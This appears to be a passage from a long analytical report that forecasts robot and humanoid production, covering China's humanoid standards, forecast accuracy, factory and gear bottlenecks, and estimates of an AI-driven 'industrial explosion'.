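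China is writing rules specifically for humanoid robots, and these rules matter abroad because Chinese companies make nearly all humanoids. In February 2026 China released a framework covering six areas and listing an initial 52 standards, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. A draft guideline then called for at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that regulators recently approved six national standards, at least one of which is voluntary.

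The mandatory standards are at a much earlier stage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine of them on 2 December 2026. One covers ethics, and the others cover subjects such as mechanical safety, cryptography, personal data and data recording (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). The ethics standard would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode. Users would have to agree before any intimate contact. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident.

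MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) asks for comments by 9 December on the plan to write these standards, not on finished texts, so The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) is slightly premature in calling the proposals "draft rules". Drafting is expected to take 18 months, according to AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), so the standards are unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. Xinhua says China has no mandatory standard on the subject of the ethics standard. UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to write that standard. They know the machines best, but they also have an interest in requirements that their current models already meet.

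### Should governments regulate now?

Perlo and colleagues find the largest gaps in economic and social policy. Existing rules for robots, driverless cars and software agents don't deal adequately with lost jobs, concentrated power or emotional attachment. These rules are a better starting point for physical and informational risks, but Perlo and colleagues still see a need for a way to certify robots that move freely among people, reliable safety tests, and clear rules for monitoring robots after sale.

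One proposal is for governments to require safety tests and certification before AI-controlled robots enter public use. Each robot would come with a document stating how its developer trained it, how it performed in safety tests and where it is meant to work. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. A recorder would store sensor data from the minutes before an accident, though these recordings would appeal to hackers.

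Liability also needs clearer rules. If a humanoid in a care home injures a resident the day after an update, the home, the robot's maker and the developer of its AI model could each blame the others. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 avoids this for driverless cars by naming in advance a company that is responsible for the vehicle while it drives itself. German law holds the keeper of a highly automated car strictly liable, which helps victims get compensation. Perlo and colleagues object that this leaves out the companies that built and updated the machine, but also warn that strict product liability could deter makers from selling useful robots.

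Perlo and colleagues consider several arguments against regulating early. Companies may compete on safety without being required to, as Apple does on privacy. Short battery life and limited movement restrict what today's robots can do, which gives engineers time to make them safer. Many of the risks come from the underlying language models, so safer models would reduce them. They reply that competition can also push companies to sell too soon, and that a safe language model doesn't prevent a mechanical failure or a flaw in a robot's online services.

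Regulators have some reason to be patient. Few robot accidents have been recorded, and the worst known humanoid incidents happened during programmed shows, which organisers can make safer by keeping the audience at a distance. Detailed tests written now for household robots could also be a poor fit for the next generation of robots. If robots fail independently of one another, regulators can adjust the rules as injuries accumulate.

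This doesn't work for faults shared by many robots, because there may be no warning before the full accident. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules on staged updates, prompt repair of security flaws and reporting of dangerous movements. Regulators can write these rules without knowing what a household robot will look like in five years, and the reports would supply the fault rate missing from the exposure estimate.

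## How to forecast robot production

How many people robots could injure or replace depends on how many robots companies build. The simplest forecast starts from current production and assumes the same growth rate will continue. In April 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of 2025 production for five kinds of robot, along with how long production of each had recently taken to double. The growth rates below come from those doubling times.

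| | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | about 33 million | 42 months | 22% |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 29% |

### Extending the trends

A doubling time turns into a forecast as follows:

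Production after *t* months = production now × 2 ^ (*t* ÷ doubling time in months)

For humanoids in 2031, 72 months after 2025, this gives 16,000 × 2 ^ (72 ÷ 6) = 16,000 × 4,096, or about 65 million. The world now builds roughly that many passenger cars a year. Epoch AI's own extrapolation for 2031 is about 75 million.

For wheeled robots, the formula gives 108 million in 2031 and Epoch AI gives 593 million, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

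| | Made in 2031, by the formula | Made from 2026 to 2031 | Epoch AI's figure for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 65 million | 87 million | 75 million |
| Quadrupeds | 12 million | 21 million | 24 million |
| Drones | 73 million | 254 million | 312 million |
| Wheeled robots | 108 million | 419 million | 593 million |

For the last three rows, Epoch AI's figures are much closer to the six-year totals, and adding robots built before 2026 narrows the gap further. The figures are therefore probably running totals of robots built rather than yearly production. The humanoid figure also fits, because a doubling time of 6.1 months, which rounds to 6, gives a running total of 75 million. Humanoid production in 2031 would then be about 56 million.

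These differences are small compared with the effect of the doubling time. Makers would build 4.1 million humanoids in 2031 if production doubled every nine months, but only a million if it doubled every twelve.

Epoch AI distrusts the humanoid trend for two reasons. First, production started from almost nothing, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Second, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand won't be enough to raise production into the millions. Epoch AI still gives the trend some weight, because humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage. Makers have also barely begun to invest in automated production lines, so they still have room to increase output.

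Epoch AI considers quadrupeds a better guide, since customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell entry-level models for about $1,600, more than 90% below the prices of the American maker Boston Dynamics. But the starting figure for quadrupeds is uncertain, because Smart Analytics Global counted nearly 53,000 humanoids and quadrupeds together in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimates for the two add up to 97,000.

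Epoch AI gives a doubling time of 98 months, or about eight years, for robot arms and describes its doubling times as the trend from 2022 to 2025. But factory installations grew by only 2.9% a year over that period, a rate that would double them in 24 years. The 98-month figure matches the ten-year average. The longer period is the better choice for an established product, because a few flat years in a short period can make growth look as if it has ended.

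### The record for factory robots

Only factory robots have enough years of published forecasts to check against results. The IFR publishes a forecast each autumn, when the current year is about three-quarters over.

In October 2022, just after installations had jumped by 31%, *World Robotics 2022* (International Federation of Robotics, 2022) forecast that they would rise every year and reach 690,000 in 2025. A year later, Müller (2023), in *World Robotics 2023*, still expected more than 590,000 robots in 2023 and 600,000 in 2024, but installations had stopped growing. Müller (2024), in *World Robotics 2024*, then forecast a flat year, and Scheuter (2024), in his *Foreword* to that edition, expected 601,600 robots by 2027. Factories installed more than that in 2025, two years early. In September 2025, Müller had forecast 575,000 for the year.

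| Forecast published in | For the year | Forecast | Result | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2022 | 570,000 | 553,000 | +3% |
| 2022 | 2023 | 614,000 | 541,000 | +13% |
| 2022 | 2024 | 653,000 | 542,000 | +20% |
| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | 603,000 | +14% |
| 2023 | 2023 | over 590,000 | 541,000 | +9% |
| 2023 | 2024 | 600,000 | 542,000 | +11% |
| 2024 | 2024 | 541,000 | 542,000 | −0.2% |
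| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | 603,000 | −5% |

The forecasts follow recent market sentiment. They were too high after a boom and too low after a plateau, as one would expect if they rely partly on what leading manufacturers think.

The near-perfect forecast for 2024 was partly luck, because errors for different regions offset each other. China installed 19,000 more robots than Müller expected, and North America at least 6,000 fewer. In 2025 nothing offset the error for China. Müller thought China could achieve growth of about 10%, to some 325,000 robots, but it installed 354,000. That gap of 29,000 is as large as the whole error in the world forecast, so the accuracy of a world forecast depends mostly on predicting Chinese demand.

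The IFR now expects installations to grow from 603,000 in 2025 to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is 7.5% a year, a little below the ten-year average of 9.0%. Forecasts for the current year have missed by up to 9%, so the 2026 figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 600,000 to 710,000. The worst miss for a later year was 20%, and an error of that size would put 2029 between about 645,000 and 970,000. The top of that range is only 60% above the 2025 figure, so explosive growth by 2029 is implausible even allowing for forecast error.

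### Humanoid forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for humanoids have a much shorter record, and forecasters have had to revise them within months. In early June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China that year. By 1 July the bank had raised its forecast to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

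Worldwide forecasts for 2026 differ by almost a factor of two. In August Counterpoint Research (2026) projected more than 50,000 shipments. Smart Analytics Global expects around 60,000, GDN Online (2026) reports, and Bank of America estimates 90,000, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, as Eastmoney reported. The rest would have to come in the last quarter:

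| | Forecast for 2026 | Needed in the last quarter | Compared with the third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | over 50,000 | 12,000 | −25% |
| Smart Analytics Global | about 60,000 | 22,000 | +38% |
| Doubling every six months | 64,000 | 26,000 | +63% |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 52,000 | +225% |

Counterpoint's forecast looks safe, since shipments could fall by 25% in the fourth quarter and still reach it. A total of 60,000 is possible, because third-quarter shipments were about 45% above the quarterly average for the first half. But Smart Analytics Global counts fewer robots than Counterpoint. If its third-quarter count is lower by the same proportion as in the first half, it has recorded about 33,000 robots so far, and shipments would have to double in the fourth quarter to reach its forecast.

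Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoid shipments is very unlikely to come true by Counterpoint's count, because makers would have to ship more in three months than in the previous nine. It could still come true by a count that includes many more kinds of machine, which is one reason to define "humanoid" before judging any humanoid forecast.

The comparison also shows whether the six-month doubling is continuing. If the last quarter only matches the third, the year will end at about 54,000 humanoids, 3.4 times Counterpoint's count for 2025. That is a doubling time of 6.8 months. Even this small slowdown, extended to 2031, gives 24 million humanoids instead of 65 million.

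Manufacturers' targets also need checking against deliveries. UBTech raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 units to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half of the year, so it would need to ship at least 4,000 Walker S robots in the second half to meet the target.

### Humanoid forecasts for 2030

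IDC expects more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, Smart Analytics Global expects half a million, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 446,000, reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange, covers only sales to outside customers in China. The last column shows how fast shipments would have to double between the starting year and 2030 to meet each forecast.

| | Starting figure | 2030 | Doubling time |
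|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 18,000 in 2025 | over 510,000 | 12 months |
| Bank of America | 90,000 in 2026 | 1.2 million | 13 months |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 in 2026 | 446,000 | 15 months |
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 in 2026 | 500,000 | 16 months |
| Recent trend | 16,000 in 2025 | 16 million | 6 months |

All four forecasters expect growth to slow to about half its recent pace or less, but they still expect shipments to multiply at least eightfold in four years. That increase requires a new kind of customer, because laboratories and dance shows can't use half a million humanoids a year.

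An earlier forecast by Counterpoint Research shows that a firm can predict the number of robots correctly but misjudge how they will be used. Counterpoint expected cumulative installations to pass 100,000 by 2027, and at the pace of the third quarter of 2026 they will pass that mark around the middle of 2027. It also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of installations in 2027. Factories and warehouses took 18% in the first half of 2026, so that share would have to quadruple in little more than a year.

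Falling prices could attract new customers, but Morgan Stanley doesn't seem to expect prices to fall much. It forecasts that China's humanoid market will grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030. If its revenue and shipment figures belong to the same forecast, they imply that the average price will fall only from $40,000 to about $34,000.

### What a sudden jump in usefulness would do

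None of these forecasts allows for a sudden breakthrough, so Epoch AI asked what would happen if humanoids, or robot arms on wheels, became able to do most manual work. Demand would be almost unlimited and makers could raise all the money they wanted, so the forecast would depend on how fast the industry could expand.

Epoch AI looked for precedents in wars and compared the factor by which production grew each year before and after demand jumped. The last column shows the acceleration, which is the later factor divided by the earlier one.

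| | Before, per year | After, per year | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.24 |
| American tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.45 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.65 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.19 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.70 |

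Epoch AI concludes that a demand shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Four of the six cases fall within this range if the factor for fighter planes, 2.24, is rounded down. Synthetic rubber is far above the range, and drones are below it.

Rubber's growth is easy to explain because the American industry barely existed before the war. Building it still took four years and enormous public funding. The drone figure is stranger, because it is the only case that involves robots and it shows the weakest response. Ukraine went from making small attack drones in artisan workshops to making more than two million a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 32%. The row probably describes world production of all kinds of drones, of which attack drones were long a minor part. If so, it is weak evidence of how quickly makers of one type of robot can respond.

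Epoch AI multiplies current growth by the range of 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped production grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth, which doubles production about every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives fivefold growth, which doubles production about every five months. Epoch AI itself gives a doubling time of five to eight months, and 10 to 16 months for mature types such as arms, vacuums and drones.

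This method needs an adjustment for humanoids. Their production already quadruples each year, which is close to the fastest wartime rate in the table. Speeding that up by a further factor of 1.4 to 2.2 would mean production growing 5.6 to 8.8 times a year, and none of the six industries grew that fast, even under government direction. Epoch AI therefore assumes that humanoid growth first slows to a doubling time of about nine months, which brings production to roughly 200,000 a year when the shock arrives at the end of 2027.

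That starting point still looks reasonable. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, and doubling every nine months would take this to a little over 200,000 by the end of 2027. Three years of accelerated growth then gives:

- at the low end, 200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ = 8.8 million a year
- at the high end, 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ = 34 million a year

Here 2.52 is the yearly growth factor for a nine-month doubling time. Epoch AI rounds the result to between 10 and 30 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030. For quadrupeds, starting from 500,000, it gets 15 to 60 million.

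Robot production could grow faster or slower than these precedents suggest. A robot that replaces most manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so companies would have a stronger motive to solve each bottleneck. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and no company can order its competitors to make its robots. Tank designs were also settled enough to build by the thousand, while humanoid makers still change their robots' hands, joints and motors from one model to the next. A maker that freezes its design early can expand sooner but risks mass-producing a robot that customers no longer want two years later.

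### How long factories take to build

Historical growth rates don't show what would limit robot production, so Epoch AI also made a bottom-up estimate that considers how quickly factories can be built. Assembling a car resembles assembling a humanoid more than most other factory work does, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With unlimited money, a factory in China would probably take six to nine months to build, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more.

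Western robot makers can save time by converting car plants. Ford switched its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from combustion to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, new Chinese factories could produce their first robots between July and September 2028. Converted American plants could follow by that autumn, but new Western plants would not deliver robots before 2030.

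For the amount of factory space, Epoch AI starts from RoboFab, a plant of 70,000 square feet where the American company Agility builds humanoids. Agility aims to make 10,000 a year there. Epoch AI assumes that the plant will reach 60% of this target:

Robots per square foot = 6,000 ÷ 70,000 = about 0.09 a year

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so it is believable that humanoid factories could make about 0.09 robots per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equivalent to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Making the 65 million predicted by the simple extrapolation would take more than 130 such plants.

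RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and would have to make at least twelve times as many on the same floor to reach this density. No one has yet tested at scale the assumption that a humanoid line can run like a car line.

The number of workers is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the 20 large plants would need about 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. It notes that RoboFab's planned staffing would give a higher number but doesn't state it. Agility plans 500 staff for RoboFab's 70,000 square feet, and at that ratio 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000 workers. Larger plants would surely need fewer people per robot. Still, 40,000 to 120,000 looks optimistic, and hiring could take longer than the year Epoch AI allows for training alongside construction.

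### Which parts would run out first

A finished factory also needs parts. To find the scarcest one, Epoch AI compared the world's current output of each part with the number in a fairly simple humanoid:

Humanoids per year = world output of a part ÷ parts per humanoid

Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors a year, and a million humanoids would take less than 0.1% of the cameras. The scarce part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers.

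| Type of reducer | World output per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, common in elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The lowest result sets the limit, so current output allows at most 500,000 humanoids a year. That is about 30 times production in 2025 but only eight times the rate in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments doubled every nine months, they would reach the limit in late 2028.

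In practice the limit is lower, because other machines need the same gears. If each of the 603,000 factory robots installed in 2025 contained two cycloidal reducers, they would use 1.2 million of the world's 2 million. The remaining 800,000 or so would be enough for 200,000 humanoids. Humanoid makers could outbid arm makers for more gears, but then fewer factory arms would be built.

Better hands would lower the limit further. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints, and Epoch AI thinks such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. If a humanoid needed 66 reducers instead of 22 and all the extra ones were strain wave gears, current output would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. The small gears in fingers may also need production lines that existing suppliers don't have. But warehouse work and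 light manufacturing often need only a simple gripper, so many useful robots could do without such hands.

Reducers are easier to make than advanced computer chips, which take years and special factories to produce. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than chipmakers', and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already taking business from Japanese ones by accepting lower profits and investing heavily. Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. With a shock, it considers a 10- to 30-fold rise plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million.

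Other parts would become scarce before then. Suppliers now make enough torque sensors, which measure the force at a joint, and high-resolution encoders, which measure its angle, for 1.25 million humanoids a year. The limit is 1.5 million for planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, and about 4.5 million for servo motors. To build 15 million humanoids, suppliers would have to make twelve times as many torque sensors and encoders as now, as well as all the reducers. Epoch AI thinks the real limits are probably higher, since public data miss some of the output.

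These numbers can be used to check a company's announcement. A maker that promises a million humanoids a year by the end of 2028 needs about 11 million square feet of factory space, or two plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. That is feasible in China if construction starts by early 2028. Each year the maker also needs 6 million planetary and 4 million cycloidal reducers, twice the world's current output of each, and as many strain wave gears as the world makes now. Contracts with gear suppliers would therefore be much better evidence for the promise than pictures of a new assembly hall.

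### What production could reach by 2030

Epoch AI combines the factory and gear estimates into ranges for the end of 2030, three years after the assumed shock. The ranges are annual production rates at that date, not totals for the year.

| | Clearly achievable | Plausible with a strong effort | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | well over 20 million |
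| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid range is lower than the 10 to 30 million estimated from wartime growth rates. Makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of rapid production, and gear suppliers would need the first year or so to expand. Drone production can increase sooner because small workshops can assemble drones, as Ukraine's did. The likely bottlenecks for drones are propellers, which are easier to make than precision gears, and possibly chips.

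Simply extending the recent humanoid trend gives 16 million for 2030, more than Epoch AI thinks makers could produce without unusual luck, even with unlimited demand. The market forecasts of about half a million to 1.2 million fall below Epoch AI's "clearly achievable" range, which makes sense because the forecasters don't assume that humanoids will be able to do most manual work by the end of 2027.

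That assumption is the weakest part of the scenario. Epoch AI chose the end of 2027 to make the timing concrete and doesn't predict a shock then. In late 2026 the best general model still failed more than half its attempts in the Ember-0 robot test, although its success rate had doubled in two months. If the shock came two years later, nearly all the extra production would also come about two years later, and humanoid output in 2030 would depend on ordinary demand.

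Billions of people do physical work, and even at 10 million humanoids a year, makers would need a century to build one billion. Production would therefore have to keep growing for many years after 2030 before humanoids could do a large share of the world's manual labour. Epoch AI also assumes that human engineers, managers and workers run the whole expansion. It expects that robots able to build factories and parts would shorten these times, but only after the first few waves of production.

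## How fast robots could multiply if they built robots

A company that doubles its machines today also has to find more people to run them, which limits how fast it can grow. If robots could do all the work of making robots, factories and power stations, industry could build its own workforce, and each year's output would add to the next year's capacity. Researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for the runaway growth that might follow.

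Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this might unfold in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a "rough research note". The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

### Three stages

In the first stage, AI can do office and research work but robots are still clumsy. People do the physical work under AI's direction, for example with a phone whose camera lets the AI watch the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

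| Source of the gain | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in manual jobs produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | The best firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work |

*The Industrial Explosion* multiplies 2 × 3 × 2 to get 12, which it rounds to about 10. The last factor, growth in the manual workforce, looks too high for the world as a whole because manual workers already far outnumber office workers, as a reader of the LessWrong version pointed out. If the manual workforce grew by only a quarter, the product would be 7.5. Another critic, David Manheim, thinks the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. A more basic problem is that workers need equipment. A car plant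 whose staff become six times as productive still has the same presses and paint ovens, so output can't rise sixfold until somebody builds more of them.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including making more machines. One factory makes parts for machines that another factory uses to make parts, so the whole group can reproduce itself without any single robot having to copy itself. Many of the robots may be humanoids at first, because existing equipment suits human hands, but more specialised designs would probably replace them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year.

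The third stage relies on much smaller machines, eventually ones that assemble things atom by atom. Small things are quicker to build, and small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time. These animals show that it is physically possible for something with a brain to multiply that fast. But nobody knows how to design a machine that can do so and also build something like a power station.

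### Why faster AI research would come first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to speed up AI research before it speeds up factories. AI research takes place on computers, involves a fairly narrow range of tasks and leaves plenty of records to learn from. Physical work is more varied, and recording it is expensive.

They also expect physical growth to be slower once it starts. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years. Robots also take longer to copy. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model soon after training it, but even a perfect humanoid would take years to produce by the million.

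One reader noted that millions of cars and drones already exist, and that better software could make them autonomous almost at once, without new factories. This gain would happen only once, because software can't increase the number of machines.

### From a six-year doubling to a one-year doubling

The number of robots in the world most recently took about six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. They use two methods to estimate the doubling time if robots built robots, and both give a much shorter time. Both methods assume today's machines and abundant AI to run them.

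One estimate starts from the value of existing factories. In 2022 American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years. Wages now make up roughly half of production costs, but Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to cost less than people and automated factories to run day and night. They also think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Without that speedup, which rests on the same guesses as the first stage, the estimate stays at about two years.

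The other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its price. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to one to two years, for two reasons. First, a robot's price normally includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, because the factory will go on making robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots has to double within one year, the owners must recover the whole cost in that year, and this part of the price rises tenfold. Second, building factories in weeks would be very expensive. Removing the salaries of human engineers and managers brings the estimate back to about one year.

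The essay's main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix with the calculations concludes with "a few years". Over ten years, the number of robots would grow by a factor of 1,024 if it doubled every year, but only by a factor of about 10 if it doubled every three years.

Five million robots would become 10 million in six years at the recent pace, and 320 million if the number doubled every year. This comparison needs care because the recent pace reflects how many robots companies chose to buy for factories that people run, while the one-year doubling time is an estimate of how fast a fully automated industry could copy itself if it reinvested nearly everything.

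### How learning curves shorten later doublings

Products usually become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If robots take half as much effort to build, the same factories can build them twice as fast, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. They found about 3 doublings for the whole economy and between 1 and 10 for most industries. The only estimate they found for robots was 1 doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which published no raw data. They settled on a range of 1 to 5.

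With a first doubling time of one year, learning would have the following effect:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

In the middle case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the tenth takes about six weeks. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so something must interrupt it. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit, since 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids as efficient as human bodies.

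Slower cost reductions in one part of industry could interrupt the pattern much earlier. Robots need buildings, electricity and raw materials, and if the cost of power stations falls more slowly than the cost of robots, power station construction will limit how fast robots can multiply. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this problem but don't include it in their calculation.

### Binder's estimate from input-output tables

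Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tried to cover the rest of the economy as well. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. It then uses input-output tables, which are government accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

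A simplified economy shows the principle. Suppose its buildings and machines are worth $100 billion and produce $150 billion of goods a year. Industry uses up $80 billion of these goods as materials and energy, and another $10 billion replaces worn-out equipment. If labour is free and nobody consumes anything, the remaining $60 billion can become new buildings and machines:

Growth rate = (output − goods used up − wear) ÷ capital = (150 − 80 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.6 a year

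New machines immediately help make more machines, so growth compounds continuously, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

In reality, the surplus has to consist of things that can be used to build factories, which excludes services such as haircuts. Binder's technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), therefore tracks about 400 American industries, using tables for 2017. It uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same, highest possible rate. An economy with this mix makes far more machinery and metal than today's and far fewer consumer goods.

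Binder then adds the cost of replacing people. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it hardly ever stops. The AI runs in data centres, where equipment worth $425,000 replaces about 130 workers. Further rows add other complications:

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories keep today's hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
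| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| Factories run at emergency hours | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets costlier and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder's headline estimate of one doubling a year applies to an economy that reinvests everything it produces. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Factory owners have little reason to invest much more while they lack workers for new plants.

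A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing also matters more than Binder's essay suggests. In the technical version, it lengthens the doubling time at today's hours from 1.2 years to just over two.

Binder's estimate agrees well with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two aren't independent. Both rely on American data about the value of factory equipment, Binder suggested one of the methods in the earlier essay, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

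### The first doubling takes longer

Today's economy doesn't have the mix of industries that grows fastest, and shifting to it would take time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models this transition, using energy output to measure the economy's size. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start out small compared with what rapid growth requires. Power generation grows slowest because it is already large and each addition needs a lot of equipment.

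If the economy saves half its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again after another 2.3, so it is four times as large after 6.6 years. At the headline rate of one doubling a year from the start, it would be almost 100 times as large by then.

The number of robots grows faster, passing 20 million around the fourth year and reaching hundreds of millions by the eighth if factories run around the clock. Binder notes that the early growth is broadly similar to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year after a sudden jump in demand. All these periods begin when full automation becomes possible, and the model doesn't predict when that will be.

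### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder gives a simple example of why investors would rush to build robots. A robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour:

Payback time = price ÷ value of work per hour = $30,000 ÷ $30 = 1,000 hours

A robot that worked all 168 hours of the week would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours. The assumed price is about what the average humanoid cost in early 2026, but working nonstop is not yet realistic. At the pace of Figure's robots at BMW, 1,000 hours would take almost nine months.

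Suppose the robot works at half human speed for 40 hours a week. It then does $15 worth of work an hour, or $600 a week, and needs 50 weeks to earn its price. Now add $100 a week for repairs and a technician who costs $40 an hour and looks after several robots. These two costs are invented, as is the number of robots per technician:

| Robot | Value of work per week | Repairs and supervision per week | Payback time |
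|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, never stops | $5,040 | none | 6 weeks |
| Half speed, 40 hours a week | $600 | none | 50 weeks |
| The same, with repairs | $600 | $100 | 60 weeks |
| The same, one technician for 8 robots | $600 | $300 | 100 weeks |
| The same, one technician for 4 robots | $600 | $500 | 300 weeks |
| The same, one technician for 3 robots | $600 | $633 | never |

The payback time depends most on how much human help the robots need. Going from eight robots per technician to four triples it, and at three each robot loses money every week, whatever its purchase price. A forecast that gives only the robot's price and an hourly wage therefore omits the number of robots per technician, which may decide whether anyone buys one. Installation would lengthen the payback further, as it does for factory arms.

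Robots can take longer to double in number than to earn back their price. Six weeks of earnings might cover the price of a second robot, but someone still has to make its gears and find room for it on an assembly line. If thousands of owners reinvest at once, they bid up the price of gears until suppliers build more factories.

### Would materials or energy run out?

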